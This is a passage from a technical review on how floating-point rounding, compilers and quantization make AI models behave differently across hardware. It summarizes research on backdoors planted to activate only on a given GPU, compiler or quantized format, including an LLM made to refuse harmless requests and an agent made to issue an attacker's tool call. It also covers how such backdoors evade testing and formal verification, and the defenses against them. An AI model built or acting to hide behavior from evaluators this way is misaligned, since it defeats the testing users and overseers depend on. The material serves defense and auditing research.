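*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* comes closest to describing exploitation. According to the paper, the optimizer "exploits numerical artifacts" in the trainer's calculation, so some of its updates do not improve the model when the inference engine runs it. The researchers checked whether each update moved token probabilities in the intended direction. Over the first ten steps of one run, 17.3 percent moved the wrong way with vLLM, compared with none with VeXact.

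The optimizer makes mistakes here because its information is slightly wrong, and the model gets worse as a result. "Exploits" is therefore a misleading word for this. The reward depends on text that the inference engine generates, so a change that looks good only in the trainer's arithmetic does not raise the reward. In Foerster's experiment, by contrast, the search scored the network with its rounding in place and kept whatever raised the score.

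A language model that had learned to use its arithmetic would do better, or behave in some particular way, because of how one program or chip rounds, and would lose that behavior when the same weights ran with other kernels. None of these studies reports such a model, but they tested for instability rather than learned dependence, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such model exists.

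Before any further training, Qi and colleagues had their 1.5-billion-parameter model answer each AIME question 32 times in each of three formats. Its average accuracy was 29.9 percent in bfloat16, 30.9 percent in float16 and 28.4 percent in float32. The format can change a particular answer, but it had little effect on this model's average accuracy. One would expect a larger effect if the model's skill relied on one kind of rounding.

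Ordinary training conditions probably also discourage such a dependence. The engine's batch size keeps changing, which changes the order of its additions, so a trick that needed one particular order would often fail. Jakobi varied the unreliable parts of a simulator to prevent this kind of dependence. Batch-invariant kernels remove the variation, which makes training more stable but also gives a model fixed arithmetic that it could in principle learn to rely on.

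Such a model would not need any information about its hardware, just as Thompson's circuit did not. A model that deliberately changed its behavior from one machine to another, however, would have to detect some difference in how it was running. Researchers have begun to study that ability separately. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) asks models to judge whether their own weights are quantized.

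## Models built to behave differently on different hardware

Security researchers have built models that behave differently on different machines by adjusting the weights so that differences in rounding change the behavior. A backdoor is a planted misbehavior that stays hidden until some condition activates it. The condition is usually something in the input, such as a particular phrase, but it can also be the GPU, the compiler or the number format. In that case, testing the same weights on a different setup can miss the misbehavior.

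### One image, two GPUs

Möller and colleagues, who measured the different matrix norms on the A100 and the H100, tested whether an attacker could use such differences. In their scenario, a company inspects a downloaded model on small development machines and then runs it on larger ones. The attacker alters the weights so that the model scores two labels almost equally for a chosen image, and the label it outputs depends on each GPU's rounding.

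The experiments used three image classifiers (ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a Vision Transformer) in float32, float16 and bfloat16. They ran on five NVIDIA configurations: an H100, an A100, an A40, a Quadro RTX 6000, and an A100 divided into smaller virtual GPUs. For each pair of configurations, the researchers made 100 attempts, each with a fresh copy of the model and a random image. An attempt succeeded if the model labeled the image differently on the two configurations.

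The paper reports success rates above 94 percent for every pair except the ordinary and the divided A100 running ResNet-18, which gave results identical to the last bit and so left no difference to exploit. This slightly overstates the results, because the 94 percent for the Vision Transformer in float32 is an average over the four pairs that include a given GPU. The standard deviation is 6 points, so some pairs must have fallen below 94 percent. In the two 16-bit formats, nearly all attempts succeeded apart from those on the A100 pair.

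The altered models kept a median of 99.8 percent of their original performance, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss them. Möller and colleagues could also make a model mislabel the image on one GPU and label it correctly on all the others. This worked in at least 90 percent of attempts for most combinations of model and GPU, but in only 64 to 69 percent for the Vision Transformer on the H100, the A40 and the RTX 6000.

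To find out where the difference arose, the researchers ran the first few layers of a model on one GPU, copied the intermediate result to another GPU and finished the calculation there. In ResNet-18 and EfficientNetV2-S, many small differences accumulated across the layers. In the Vision Transformer, the first layer often caused most of the difference. But the attack on that model worked almost as well when they changed only the first layer, even for GPUs that compute that layer identically. Making one operation reproducible would therefore not be enough to stop the attack.

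### A trained model as a family of functions

These results support Möller and colleagues' view of a trained model as a family of nearly identical functions f(x; h), one for each device h. The number of distinct functions depends on the model as well as the hardware. For example, the ordinary and the divided A100 compute the same function when they run ResNet-18 but different functions for the Vision Transformer.

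Suppose that moving a model to another device changes no label's score by more than δ. The leading score can fall by at most δ and the runner-up can rise by at most δ, so the predicted label can change only if the two scores were within 2δ of each other. For most images, the gap is far larger. A test on one device is therefore good evidence about typical inputs on another device, but poor evidence about an input that someone has deliberately chosen to make the gap smaller than 2δ.

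The attack is limited to a few inputs because each chosen image needs its own near tie, and the adjustments for different images interfere with one another. The success rate stayed above 50 percent for up to four images per model, then dropped too low to be useful. The experiments covered only image classifiers, and the attacker had to be able to change the weights. All the GPUs came from one manufacturer, which probably made the attack harder, since different manufacturers' software would add further numerical differences.

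### Defenses against the GPU backdoors

Möller and colleagues then checked how many of their backdoors survived various changes. The table gives the share that still worked.

| Defense | Vision Transformer | EfficientNetV2-S | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of fine-tuning | 6.0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Three steps of fine-tuning | 0.6% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Running the float32 model in lower precision | about 25% | about 20% | about 10% |

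Fine-tuning means further training, here on batches of 256 ordinary images. It probably works so well because almost any change to the weights upsets the near tie. Changing the batch size was unreliable. Depending on the model and the GPUs, nearly all, about half, about a fifth, or almost none of the backdoors still worked.

Adding random noise to the image had little effect until the noise reached about 1,000 times the spacing between neighboring floating-point numbers. Beyond that level, the backdoors quickly failed. That much noise is still much smaller than one step of brightness in an ordinary photo file, so re-saving the image in a compressed format would probably disable the backdoor too. The researchers recommend fine-tuning, which requires the user to modify the model before deploying it.

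### Compilers as the trigger

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, produced a much more general effect with unmodified compilers. Their backdoor activates only when the model has been compiled and the image contains a small pattern. The attack alters the model's weights so that the network amplifies the compiler's tiny rounding differences when the pattern is present. It works on almost any image with the pattern, so the attacker need not choose the images in advance.

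Researchers tested six image classifiers with three compilers, on a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the models gave the attacker's label to images with a particular pattern no more often than chance. After compilation, they gave that label to 96.6 to 100 percent of these images. On images without the pattern, the original and compiled models agreed at least 99.9 percent of the time. The attack also had a 99 percent success rate on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that the researchers used to classify text and code.

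Four backdoor detectors rated the uncompiled models about as clean as untouched ones, which is unsurprising because the pattern has no effect before compilation. In one test, the backdoor targeted a single compiler on a GPU. It worked on 99.8 percent of patterned images in that setting and at the rate of chance in the five others.

Fine-tuning was less effective than against the GPU backdoors. In three models it lowered the success rate from about 100 percent to 24, 18 and 5 percent, compared with 10, 10 and 1 percent for untouched models. A response to every image that contains the pattern is presumably harder to disrupt than a near tie on one image.

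Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, extended the approach to seven open-weight language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models made binary decisions, such as whether a treatment was safe. The backdoor activated only when the prompt contained a trigger word and the model ran in an optimized mode. On average it succeeded in 85.1 percent of cases with PyTorch's compiler, 61.7 percent with CUDA Graphs and 95.4 percent with 8-bit quantization. When models built for the compiler ran on the inference engine vLLM instead, the average fell to 55.3 percent, with large differences between models.

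These backdoors were not perfectly hidden. In tests of the compiler version on two of the tasks, about a tenth of prompts with the trigger word produced a wrong answer even in ordinary mode, and for one model and task nearly half did. An auditor who knew the trigger word would notice these errors, but auditors normally would not know it.

Wang and colleagues compared three defenses against the compiler version. Adding noise to the model's input lowered the average success rate from 85 to 47 percent. Calculating with higher precision lowered it only to 77 percent, but also made the misbehavior appear in ordinary mode, where a test could find it. Fine-tuning the later layers on trusted examples reduced the success rate to at most 2 percent.

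### Quantization as the trigger

Quantization changes a model far more than a new GPU or compiler does. It replaces each weight with one of a few allowed values, so many different weights end up the same. If the allowed values were whole numbers, for example, 2.6 and 3.4 would both become 3. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, describe this with the set

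E(M) = {M′ : Q(M′) = Q(M)},

which contains every full-precision model M′ that the quantization method Q turns into the same quantized model as M. They prove that models in this set can behave differently from one another before quantization. An attacker can therefore publish one that behaves well, although it becomes a quantized model that behaves badly.

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) described attacks of this kind before they reached large language models, including one that makes a model useless after quantization. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated them on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. At full precision, an altered StarCoder-3b wrote code without detectable vulnerabilities 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.5 percent for the original, so a user might prefer the altered version. After 8-bit quantization, the altered version's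 code was free of detectable vulnerabilities only 2.8 percent of the time.

An attacker who uploads a model cannot control how people run it, as *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) notes, so the attacks target popular formats. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues attacked nine variants of GGUF, a family of formats that many people use to run models on their own computers. GGUF chooses its rounding to suit each block of weights, which makes the result harder to predict but did not prevent the attacks. The share of secure code differed by as much as 88.7 percentage points between the full-precision and quantized versions.

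Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*, studied agents that call software tools, where a bad output can become an action before anyone reads it. In a demonstration using a single file of weights, the model behaved normally when served at 16-bit precision but made the attacker's tool call on every test when served at 4-bit. The backdoor also needs a trigger in the input.

| Study | Model | Behavior | Full precision | Quantized |
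|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues, 2024 | StarCoder-3b | Writes code without detected vulnerabilities | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| Egashira and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma-2b | Refuses harmless requests | 0.7% | 39.1% |
| Egashira and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma-2b | Mentions McDonald's | 0.1% | 74.7% |
| Egashira and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.2 1B | Answers harmful requests | 4.3% | 92.0% |
| Dardini and colleagues | M2M100 (translation) | Swaps terms for friend and enemy | 0% | 85.0% |
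| Liu and Yan | Six tool-calling models | Carries out the attacker's instruction | 0% | 76–100% |

The table shows strong results, but for Liu and Yan it reports only the best of three quantized formats for each model and task. Dardini and colleagues show more clearly what happens when the attacker guesses the wrong format. Their M2M100 translation model, built for 8-bit quantization, swapped 86 percent of the terms at 8 bits but only 5 percent in a common 4-bit format. Another translation model, NLLB, fell from 84 percent to 46 percent in the same 4-bit format and to 5 percent in two other 4-bit formats. Quantization also lowered overall translation quality by 2 to 6 points on a 100-point scale, which a careful user might notice. The training and test messages were synthetic and followed templates, so the swaps may have been easier to teach than with real messages.

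Adding random noise to the weights before quantization can remove these backdoors, because it pushes many weights across a rounding boundary. In the 2024 experiments, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of secure code from the quantized Phi-2 model from 18.5 to 97.5 percent, with little effect on its other scores. A standard deviation of 0.0001 was too little, and 0.01 ruined the model's ability to program. In the 2025 experiments, the right amount differed between models. For Llama 3.1 8B, 0.0001 was enough, and 0.001 began to damage the model.

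Defenders usually don't know what misbehavior to look for, so *ReQOR* (2026) proposes a repair that uses only harmless inputs. It measures how quantization changes the model's internal calculations on those inputs, then corrects the changes. The simplest protection is to test the quantized model itself, as Egashira and colleagues recommend, though a test may miss a backdoor that also needs a trigger word.

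### Whether this could happen by accident

Ordinary models can give different outputs on different machines. In Chen and colleagues' tests, compilation changed untouched classifiers' labels for as many as 6 images in 10,000. An earlier check on 100 random images had found no changes, but at that rate, a sample of 100 would include a changed label only about 6 percent of the time.

Chen and colleagues also tested 100 of the most downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face, looking for images whose label would change when the model was compiled. They found such images for 31 models. For each, they reduced the image to a set of pixels that still changed the label at least 80 percent of the time when they filled in the other pixels at random. They call these sets natural triggers.

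That term makes the result sound more alarming than it is. The search looked for near ties, which every classifier has because it has boundaries between labels. When Möller and colleagues brought an image close to a tie in the Vision Transformer without further adjustment, the GPUs disagreed in 56 percent of attempts. Such disagreements affect particular inputs and are not a consistent behavior that a model has on one machine and lacks on another.

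Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce a consistent behavior that depends on the compiler. Wang and colleagues used plain fine-tuning to train seven models to give the attacker's answer in compiled mode and the correct one in ordinary mode. In six of the seven, the attacker's answer was on average only about 6 percentage points more common in compiled mode. Fine-tuning mostly failed to produce the behavior even when it rewarded the behavior directly, and normal training contains no such reward.

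Plain fine-tuning produced a gap of nearly 80 points in the seventh model, Qwen2.5-3B, which is a reason for caution. Before any alteration, this model had scored 100 percent on the medical task in ordinary mode and 60 percent when compiled, a difference the paper does not discuss. The model may have given competing answers nearly equal probability on many similar questions, so that one small shift changed its answer to all of them.

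Zhang and colleagues saw a numerical mismatch grow during reinforcement learning. It came with a collapse in accuracy rather than a behavior tied to one program, so it is not an example of such a dependence.

The evidence that such differences can arise by accident is much stronger for quantization. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) examines unlearning, which means training a model to forget material such as private or copyrighted text. With one method, a model retained 13 percent of its original knowledge of a set of books at full precision, but about 89 percent once quantized. No one planted this difference; it arose because unlearning had barely changed the weights, so quantization rounded many of them to the same values it would have given the original weights.

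A control experiment by Egashira and colleagues helps explain when this happens. They trained a model to write insecure code, then retrained it to write secure code. The quantized model stayed insecure when they kept every weight close enough to its old value to round the same way, but not when they let the weights change freely. Developers who want to remove one behavior often prefer small changes to the weights, because large ones can damage the model's other abilities. Light safety training could therefore fail in the same way as unlearning, by removing a behavior from the full-precision model that developers test but not from the quantized copy that people use.

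## Checking that a model behaves the same on every machine

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each needs its own optimized code, but Anthropic aims for the same quality of answers on all three. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs in the software that served the model, not to its weights. No optimizer had learned to exploit these bugs, but they show how hard it can be to notice that a model has started to behave differently on some machines.

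### Three faults in the software that served Claude

From August 5, a routing fault wrongly sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a coming feature that let the model read a million tokens at once. It affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how the company spread its traffic raised the share. In the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16 percent. Follow-up messages usually went back to the same server, so some users got many bad answers and others none. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted in this period. The fault was rarer on outside cloud platforms, peaking at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI. Engineers corrected the routing on September 4 and had updated every platform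 by September 18.

Another fault corrupted the text itself. On August 25, engineers introduced a wrong setting on the TPU servers, and a time-saving step occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors. The larger models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, had the problem until August 28, and Sonnet 4 had it until September 2, when the company withdrew the change. The company now checks for unexpected characters before deploying new software.

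A compiler caused the remaining fault, which also began on the TPUs in late August. It affected the small model Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic reports the share of traffic affected only for the routing fault, so how much traffic each of the two TPU faults affected is unknown.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and trials of new software on a small group of servers did not catch the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. When complaints surged on August 29, nobody at first connected them with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed user reports with helping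 to find the faults.

Anthropic has since written evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the servers that customers use. When users complained again in the spring of 2026, the company could immediately confirm that its serving software was working. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to changes to Claude Code and two related products.

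### How the most probable token disappeared

The compiler fault affected how Claude chooses its next token. The software ranks the candidate tokens by probability and keeps them from the top down until their probabilities add up to a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999. It then draws one of these at random. This method, called top-p sampling, keeps very unlikely tokens out of the text.

Claude calculated the probabilities in bfloat16, but the part of a TPU that handles them works natively in float32. Google's compiler, XLA, therefore converts some operations to float32 to save time, unless a programmer turns this option off. As a result, steps that should have produced the same most probable token sometimes ran at different precisions and produced different ones.

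For example, suppose the two most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008. Neighboring bfloat16 numbers in this range are about 0.002 apart, so both round to 0.4004. One step computes the highest probability in float32, which is 0.4012. The next step keeps only tokens whose bfloat16 probability is at least that high. It drops both tokens, including the most probable one, because 0.4004 is less than 0.4012.

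In December 2024 the company's engineers noticed that the TPU version occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to the mixed precision and rewrote the code. They then removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed, but it had also been hiding a different bug.

Claude is too large for one chip, so the probabilities of possible next tokens are spread across dozens of chips, and ranking them all takes time. The software used a faster operation, approximate top-k, to find the k most probable tokens. This operation was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates, where they hardly matter. Because of a compiler bug, it sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most probable token. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.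 It also depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

The engineers withdrew the new code and found that an exact top-k operation was no longer much slower, so they switched to it. They also moved more operations to float32, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, small automatic checks of one part of a program. His criticism is fair. The faulty operation gave correct results on an ordinary processor, so routinely comparing those with results from the affected hardware could have exposed the bug without evaluating Claude's answers. But a test of the operation alone might have missed the bug, because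 it depended heavily on the surrounding code.

### How many samples reveal a rare fault

If a fault affects a share p of requests, the chance that n independent requests include at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Reaching a 95 percent chance takes about 3/p requests. That many requests is enough if a single bad answer is recognizable, such as one with a Thai word in an English sentence.

Most bad answers are merely worse, and then a tester has to detect a drop in the average score. Suppose a model solves 80 percent of a benchmark's questions normally and 50 percent when the fault strikes. The average falls by 0.3p, which is a quarter of a percentage point at p = 0.8 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the tester needs about

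n = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 2.8² / (0.3p)²

questions for each of the two versions. The table applies both calculations to the shares that Anthropic published for the routing fault.

| Share of requests affected | Requests needed if one bad answer is recognizable | Questions needed to detect a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 18 | 1,100 |
| 0.8% | 373 | 436,000 |
| 0.18% | 1,663 | 8.6 million |
| 0.0004% | 749,000 | 1.7 trillion |

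The 80 and 50 percent figures are assumptions, but whatever their values, a fault that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many requests to see directly and a hundred times as many to see in an average. A benchmark of 1,000 questions would have had a reasonable chance of catching the routing fault only if it ran on the production servers around the fault's worst hour.

### Comparing two machines directly

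Directly comparing the outputs of two machines can reveal almost any fault from one request. The strictest version runs the same input on both machines and compares every bit of the output. This can raise false alarms, because a different chip or batch size can change the bits even when nothing is wrong. The comparison becomes useful once batch-invariant kernels, or something similar, have removed these harmless differences, because any remaining mismatch then means that something is wrong.

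Engineers can instead accept small differences between the machines' scores. As with image labels, a tolerance of δ guarantees the same greedy choice wherever the leading score is more than 2δ ahead. The tester has to feed both machines the same text and compare their probabilities at each position, because the probabilities are no longer comparable once the texts diverge. Checking the final probabilities this way would have flagged the top-k fault whenever it occurred, since the leading token's probability dropped to zero. But it would miss an error smaller than the tolerance, and the GPU kernels in earlier sections show how hard it is to choose one tolerance for every task.

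### Statistical tests for customers

Customers of an online service usually have no access to the provider's machines and see only text, often sampled at random. They can still test whether two services draw their answers from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents such a test for people who suspect that a provider has quantized or otherwise altered a model.

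The test collects answers to the same prompts from both services and measures how similar they are. Let y and y′ be two answers from one service, z and z′ two answers from the other, and k the share of positions where two answers have the same token. The distance between the services is

E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where E is the average over many answers. It is zero if the distributions are the same, because answers then resemble each other equally within and between services.

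For example, suppose one service says "yes" half the time and "no" otherwise, while the other says "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" otherwise. Two answers match with probability 0.5 if both come from the first service, 0.58 if both come from the second, and 0.5 if one comes from each, so the distance is 0.5 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. To find out whether a measured distance could be due to chance, the program repeatedly draws two sets of answers from the reference model and records the distance between them.

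In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting a change such as quantization or a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. It was much weaker at telling a float16 copy from the full-precision original. It easily detected when the model had been replaced with a different one, unless both came from the Llama family, in which case the chance of detection was about 75 percent.

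They then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services differed from Meta's published weights, both at full precision and in float16. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Together AI, which Percy Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

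A failed test shows that there is a difference, but not whether the service is worse or what caused the difference. On programming tasks, larger distances between providers were only loosely associated with larger differences in accuracy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns against treating a pass as proof of faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

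Rare faults are especially hard to detect this way. If a share p of a service's answers are faulty and the rest are normal, the distance is p² times what it would be if every answer were faulty. For the routing fault at 0.8 percent, p² is 0.000064, so 250 answers would almost certainly not have revealed it.

### Inferring the machine from its outputs

In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) tried to work out which chip, number format and kernels had produced a model's outputs. A customer who pays for a particular GPU could use such a method to check whether the provider is using it.

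For image classifiers, the researchers searched for images so close to the border between two labels that different machines gave different answers. These images always distinguished number formats on the same GPU, but they could not distinguish two older NVIDIA cards, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti, whose calculations match. For language models, the researchers prompted the model for random words and collected the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some services return along with the text. They split each number into its sign, exponent and fraction and trained a simple classifier to recognize the patterns each setup leaves in them.

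With 256 requests, the classifier picked the right one of 18 setups 83.9 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing. The setups combined three GPUs, two number formats and three attention kernels. The classifier identified the bfloat16 setups perfectly but confused some of the float16 ones. In a test closer to commercial conditions, with a standard inference engine on rented GPUs, it reached 99.1 percent over 16 setups. Training took about 60,000 tokens per setup, which costs about $3 at 5 cents per thousand tokens, the upper price that Zhang and colleagues quote.

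These figures assume that the tester knows the model and can run it on every candidate machine. A classifier trained on other models identified the number format of an unfamiliar language model 22.7 to 60.3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing among the four formats. The classifier also needs separate training for each batch size, and a provider could hide its hardware by adding noise to the probabilities.

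If the method can't distinguish two machines because they produce the same bits, as the two older cards seem to, a test on one is also valid for the other.

### Proofs that assume exact arithmetic

Formal verification aims to prove a property for every input in some region, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. The property is most often that a classifier gives the same label to every image within a distance ε of a given one. Most verifiers prove this for the network as a formula over real numbers, but the network runs in floating point.

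*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that rounding differences can invalidate a proof. Jia and Rinard took images of digits and everyday objects that a verifier called MIPVerify had declared safe, and adjusted each image's brightness until the verifier would only just accept it. They then searched the supposedly safe region around it for an image that a real implementation would label differently, using tiny random changes to disturb the rounding.

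Researchers tested a verifier's proofs on 32 images from each of two datasets, using five implementations of the same network. They found the proof wrong in 82 of the 320 cases. One implementation, which uses a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of these. All five are meant to compute the same function, but the proof was wrong for each of them on at least some images.

Jia and Rinard object to relying on a safety margin, such as proving a property for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. They argue that nobody has shown how large the margin must be, and that an attacker who supplies the network can enlarge its rounding errors. A less exact verifier, which has some slack because it overestimates how much the outputs can change, certified none of their borderline digits, but it still failed when they designed the network themselves.

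Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined how much protection such slack gives. Lipschitz certification calculates a constant L that limits how fast the network's scores can change. Let m be the lead of the top score over another label's. The image is safe if, for every other label,

m > Lε.

In principle, slack was not enough to rule out false certificates. Murray found some in float32 for three ordinary networks, but only at distances of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002, far too small to matter. At the usual distances of 0.14 to 0.3, a search among real test images found none. Murray then altered the digit network by adding a large constant in one layer and canceling it in the next. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but floating-point numbers near a large constant are far apart, so the small useful signal picks up large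 rounding errors. The altered network was still 98.33 percent accurate. A formally verified certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images for it, and at least 24 of those certificates were false.

To fix this, Murray requires m > Lε + D, where D is an upper bound on how far rounding can shift the lead anywhere within the distance ε. This prevents false certificates under standard rounding rules, but it also rejects some safe images. On four of five image networks, the share of test images that the network labeled correctly and the method certified fell by less than three percentage points in float32. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it fell from 35.95 to 16.96 percent, then rose to 27.52 percent when Murray used measurements from a more precise run to tighten D. The extra requirement did not lower the share in float64, while in float16 the method could not certify any images.

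A verifier can also be wrong because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that even verifiers that track rounding usually do so for only one order. In float32, adding 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴ gives 512. Adding 2²⁴ first, then the ones, then −2²⁴ gives 0, because rounding removes each 1. A verifier that follows the first order reports exactly 512 and misses the possible result of 0. A long sum has too many orders to try them all, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the most extreme result is intractable in general.

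They tested ten verifier configurations on networks with planted backdoors activated by a particular precision or order of addition. All ten missed the precision backdoor, which cut accuracy from 98.11 to 0.11 percent when the format changed. All ten also missed the hardest ordering backdoor, but it stayed inactive in all eight real environments they tried, so that failure is more theoretical. Bounds like Murray's might handle reordering, since the classical estimate of the error in a sum holds for any order of its terms. But Murray's theory does not yet cover merged instructions or the special kernels of particular chips.

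A verifier can also examine the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for general-purpose program verifiers on 912 such tasks. In its basic setting, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC, another verifier, gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones.

The certifier's own arithmetic can also be at fault. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review, explains that a common way of calculating L approaches the true value from below. Stopping early therefore makes L too small and the certified distance too large.

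Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding the problem by restricting the network's numbers. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, the exact result of a layer's additions is a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the rounding error is less than half that step, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result on any machine. Quantization can therefore give identical behavior everywhere, provided the developer verifies and tests the quantized network rather than its full-precision original.

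### Whether safety results carry over to a quantized copy

Language models are far too large for most of these proofs, so developers rely on evaluations, such as counting how often a model refuses harmful requests. They may run the evaluation on one version of a model and serve another.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measures the effect of storing the KV cache in fewer bits while leaving the weights unchanged. The KV cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model does not have to recalculate them. The researchers gave several models 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The table shows how many requests the models refused, and how many they refused with a float16 cache but answered with a 4-bit cache.

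| Model | Refused, float16 | Refused, 4 bits | Earlier refusals answered at 4 bits | Refused, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 49.7% | 13.3% | 16.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 73.1% | 0.4% | 13.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 65.0% | 5.3% | 34.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.4% | 20.2% | 18.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5% | 38.4% | 15.8% | 6.6% |

At 4 bits, the overall refusal rates hardly changed, but many individual decisions did. DeepSeek-7B refused about 166 requests in float16. At 4 bits it answered about 22 of those and refused about 15 that it had answered in float16, so the changes nearly canceled out. An evaluation that reports only the overall refusal rate would miss these changes. LLaMA-3.1-8B refused 76.6 percent of requests at 3 bits, more than in float16, but it answered 12 percent of the requests it had refused in float16.

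Some of these changes may have little to do with quantization. For some requests, many models are near the threshold between refusing and complying, so any small disturbance can change the response. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) controls for this by disturbing the original model by a similar amount and counting the changes. At 2 bits this control is unnecessary, because refusals fell sharply in all five models.

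According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), quantization usually weakens a model's safety, but it can also make refusals more common, and moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or improves trustworthiness. The effect depends on the quantization method as well as the number of bits. Some methods train the model further on example data, so *Q-resafe* (2025) tests them separately with harmful examples, examples that encourage obedience, and ordinary useful ones. A developer who knows only that a copy uses 4 bits can't predict how it will behave and has to evaluate the copy itself.

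A different chip or a new compiler version normally changes only the rounding, which is a much smaller disturbance. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on 500 mathematics problems, such changes altered most of a reasoning model's answers but barely changed its average score. Refusal rates should be similarly stable in a model nobody has tampered with, though this is an inference from mathematics scores. It also depends on the new software working correctly, and Anthropic's compiler fault shows that an update can change results by much more than rounding does.

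Averages are of little use when a single failure would be serious. If a model behaves safely in all of 1,000 tests, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that it fails on fewer than about 0.3 percent of similar inputs. A rarer failure could occur on one machine and not on another, and running the same tests on both would probably not reveal it.

Anthropic sets its own "strict equivalence standards" (quoted by InfoQ) for the different chips it uses. Its stated goal is equal quality, which is looser than identical outputs, and the postmortem gives no numerical limit for acceptable differences. Zhang and colleagues argue for industry-wide standards for documenting the hardware and software behind a model. Jia and Rinard make the narrower request that every verifier specify which implementations its proofs apply to.

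### Identical arithmetic or deliberate variation

Developers can try to make every machine compute the same bits, or accept differences and test across them.

When every machine does identical arithmetic, a test result on one machine is valid for every other machine that runs the same input, and engineers can reproduce any failure a user reports. A rare fault on one machine also shows up as an obvious mismatch with the others. The main drawback is lost speed, as Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant kernels showed. According to tianpan.co's *temperature zero is not determinism* (2026), fixing how the GPU multiplies matrices was enough to reduce speed by about 20 percent on one kind of GPU. Matching results across NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium would be harder, because each chip would have to give up its fastest way of adding. Identical arithmetic also doesn't help with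 a mistake that every machine shares, and a developer who changes the reference version has to repeat the tests.

A developer can test a language model by running the same evaluation on different chips, batch sizes, number formats and compiler versions, and reporting the worst result as well as the average. This leaves each chip free to use its fastest code. Thompson and Layzell's four-chip experiment applied the same idea to evolved circuits. Three chips, three batch sizes, two formats and two compiler versions already require 36 evaluations, and the worst of 36 noisy scores will look bad by chance unless each evaluation is large. Even large evaluations do not guarantee how the model will behave on an untested combination, or on an input that an attacker has chosen for one machine.

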